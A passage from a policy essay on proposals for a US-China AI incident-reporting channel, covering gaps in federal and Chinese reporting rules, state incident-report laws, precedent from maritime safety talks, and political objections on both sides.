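Lee and Hedlin object that neither government has the information a channel would need, because AI companies in both countries do not currently supply it. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House accord doesn't require developers to report to regulators either. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

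Lee and Hedlin find that China has plenty of legal authority over AI, but responsibility is split among several agencies, some of which lack the skills to evaluate an advanced model. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which can't compel a company to give them access to its best models or let them inspect its internal records.

State law fills part of the American gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York's law sets a limit of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Chinese rules also require companies to report serious incidents quickly. These rules would produce information to share through a channel, but again they apply only when something has gone wrong, so they wouldn't cover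 a model that turned out to be much better than anyone expected.

Two papers support keeping the channel narrow. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that helping China make its AI safer could also make that AI more capable, and suggests that incident reporting is a safer subject than technical cooperation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled those maritime meetings in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. If an AI channel also closed during disputes, it would be of little use in the crises where a misunderstood AI project is most dangerous.

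China may also suspect that the United States wants information for other reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to lead to agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with modest limits on American AI. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a leader who demands inspections may be looking for a chance to attack, and Chinese officials might see American calls for transparency the same way. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China has not set out a clear public agenda of its own, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

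The Trump administration also objects to going further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration would probably object to a duty to tell China about major gains for the same reason, even if Washington first required American companies to report those gains to their own government.
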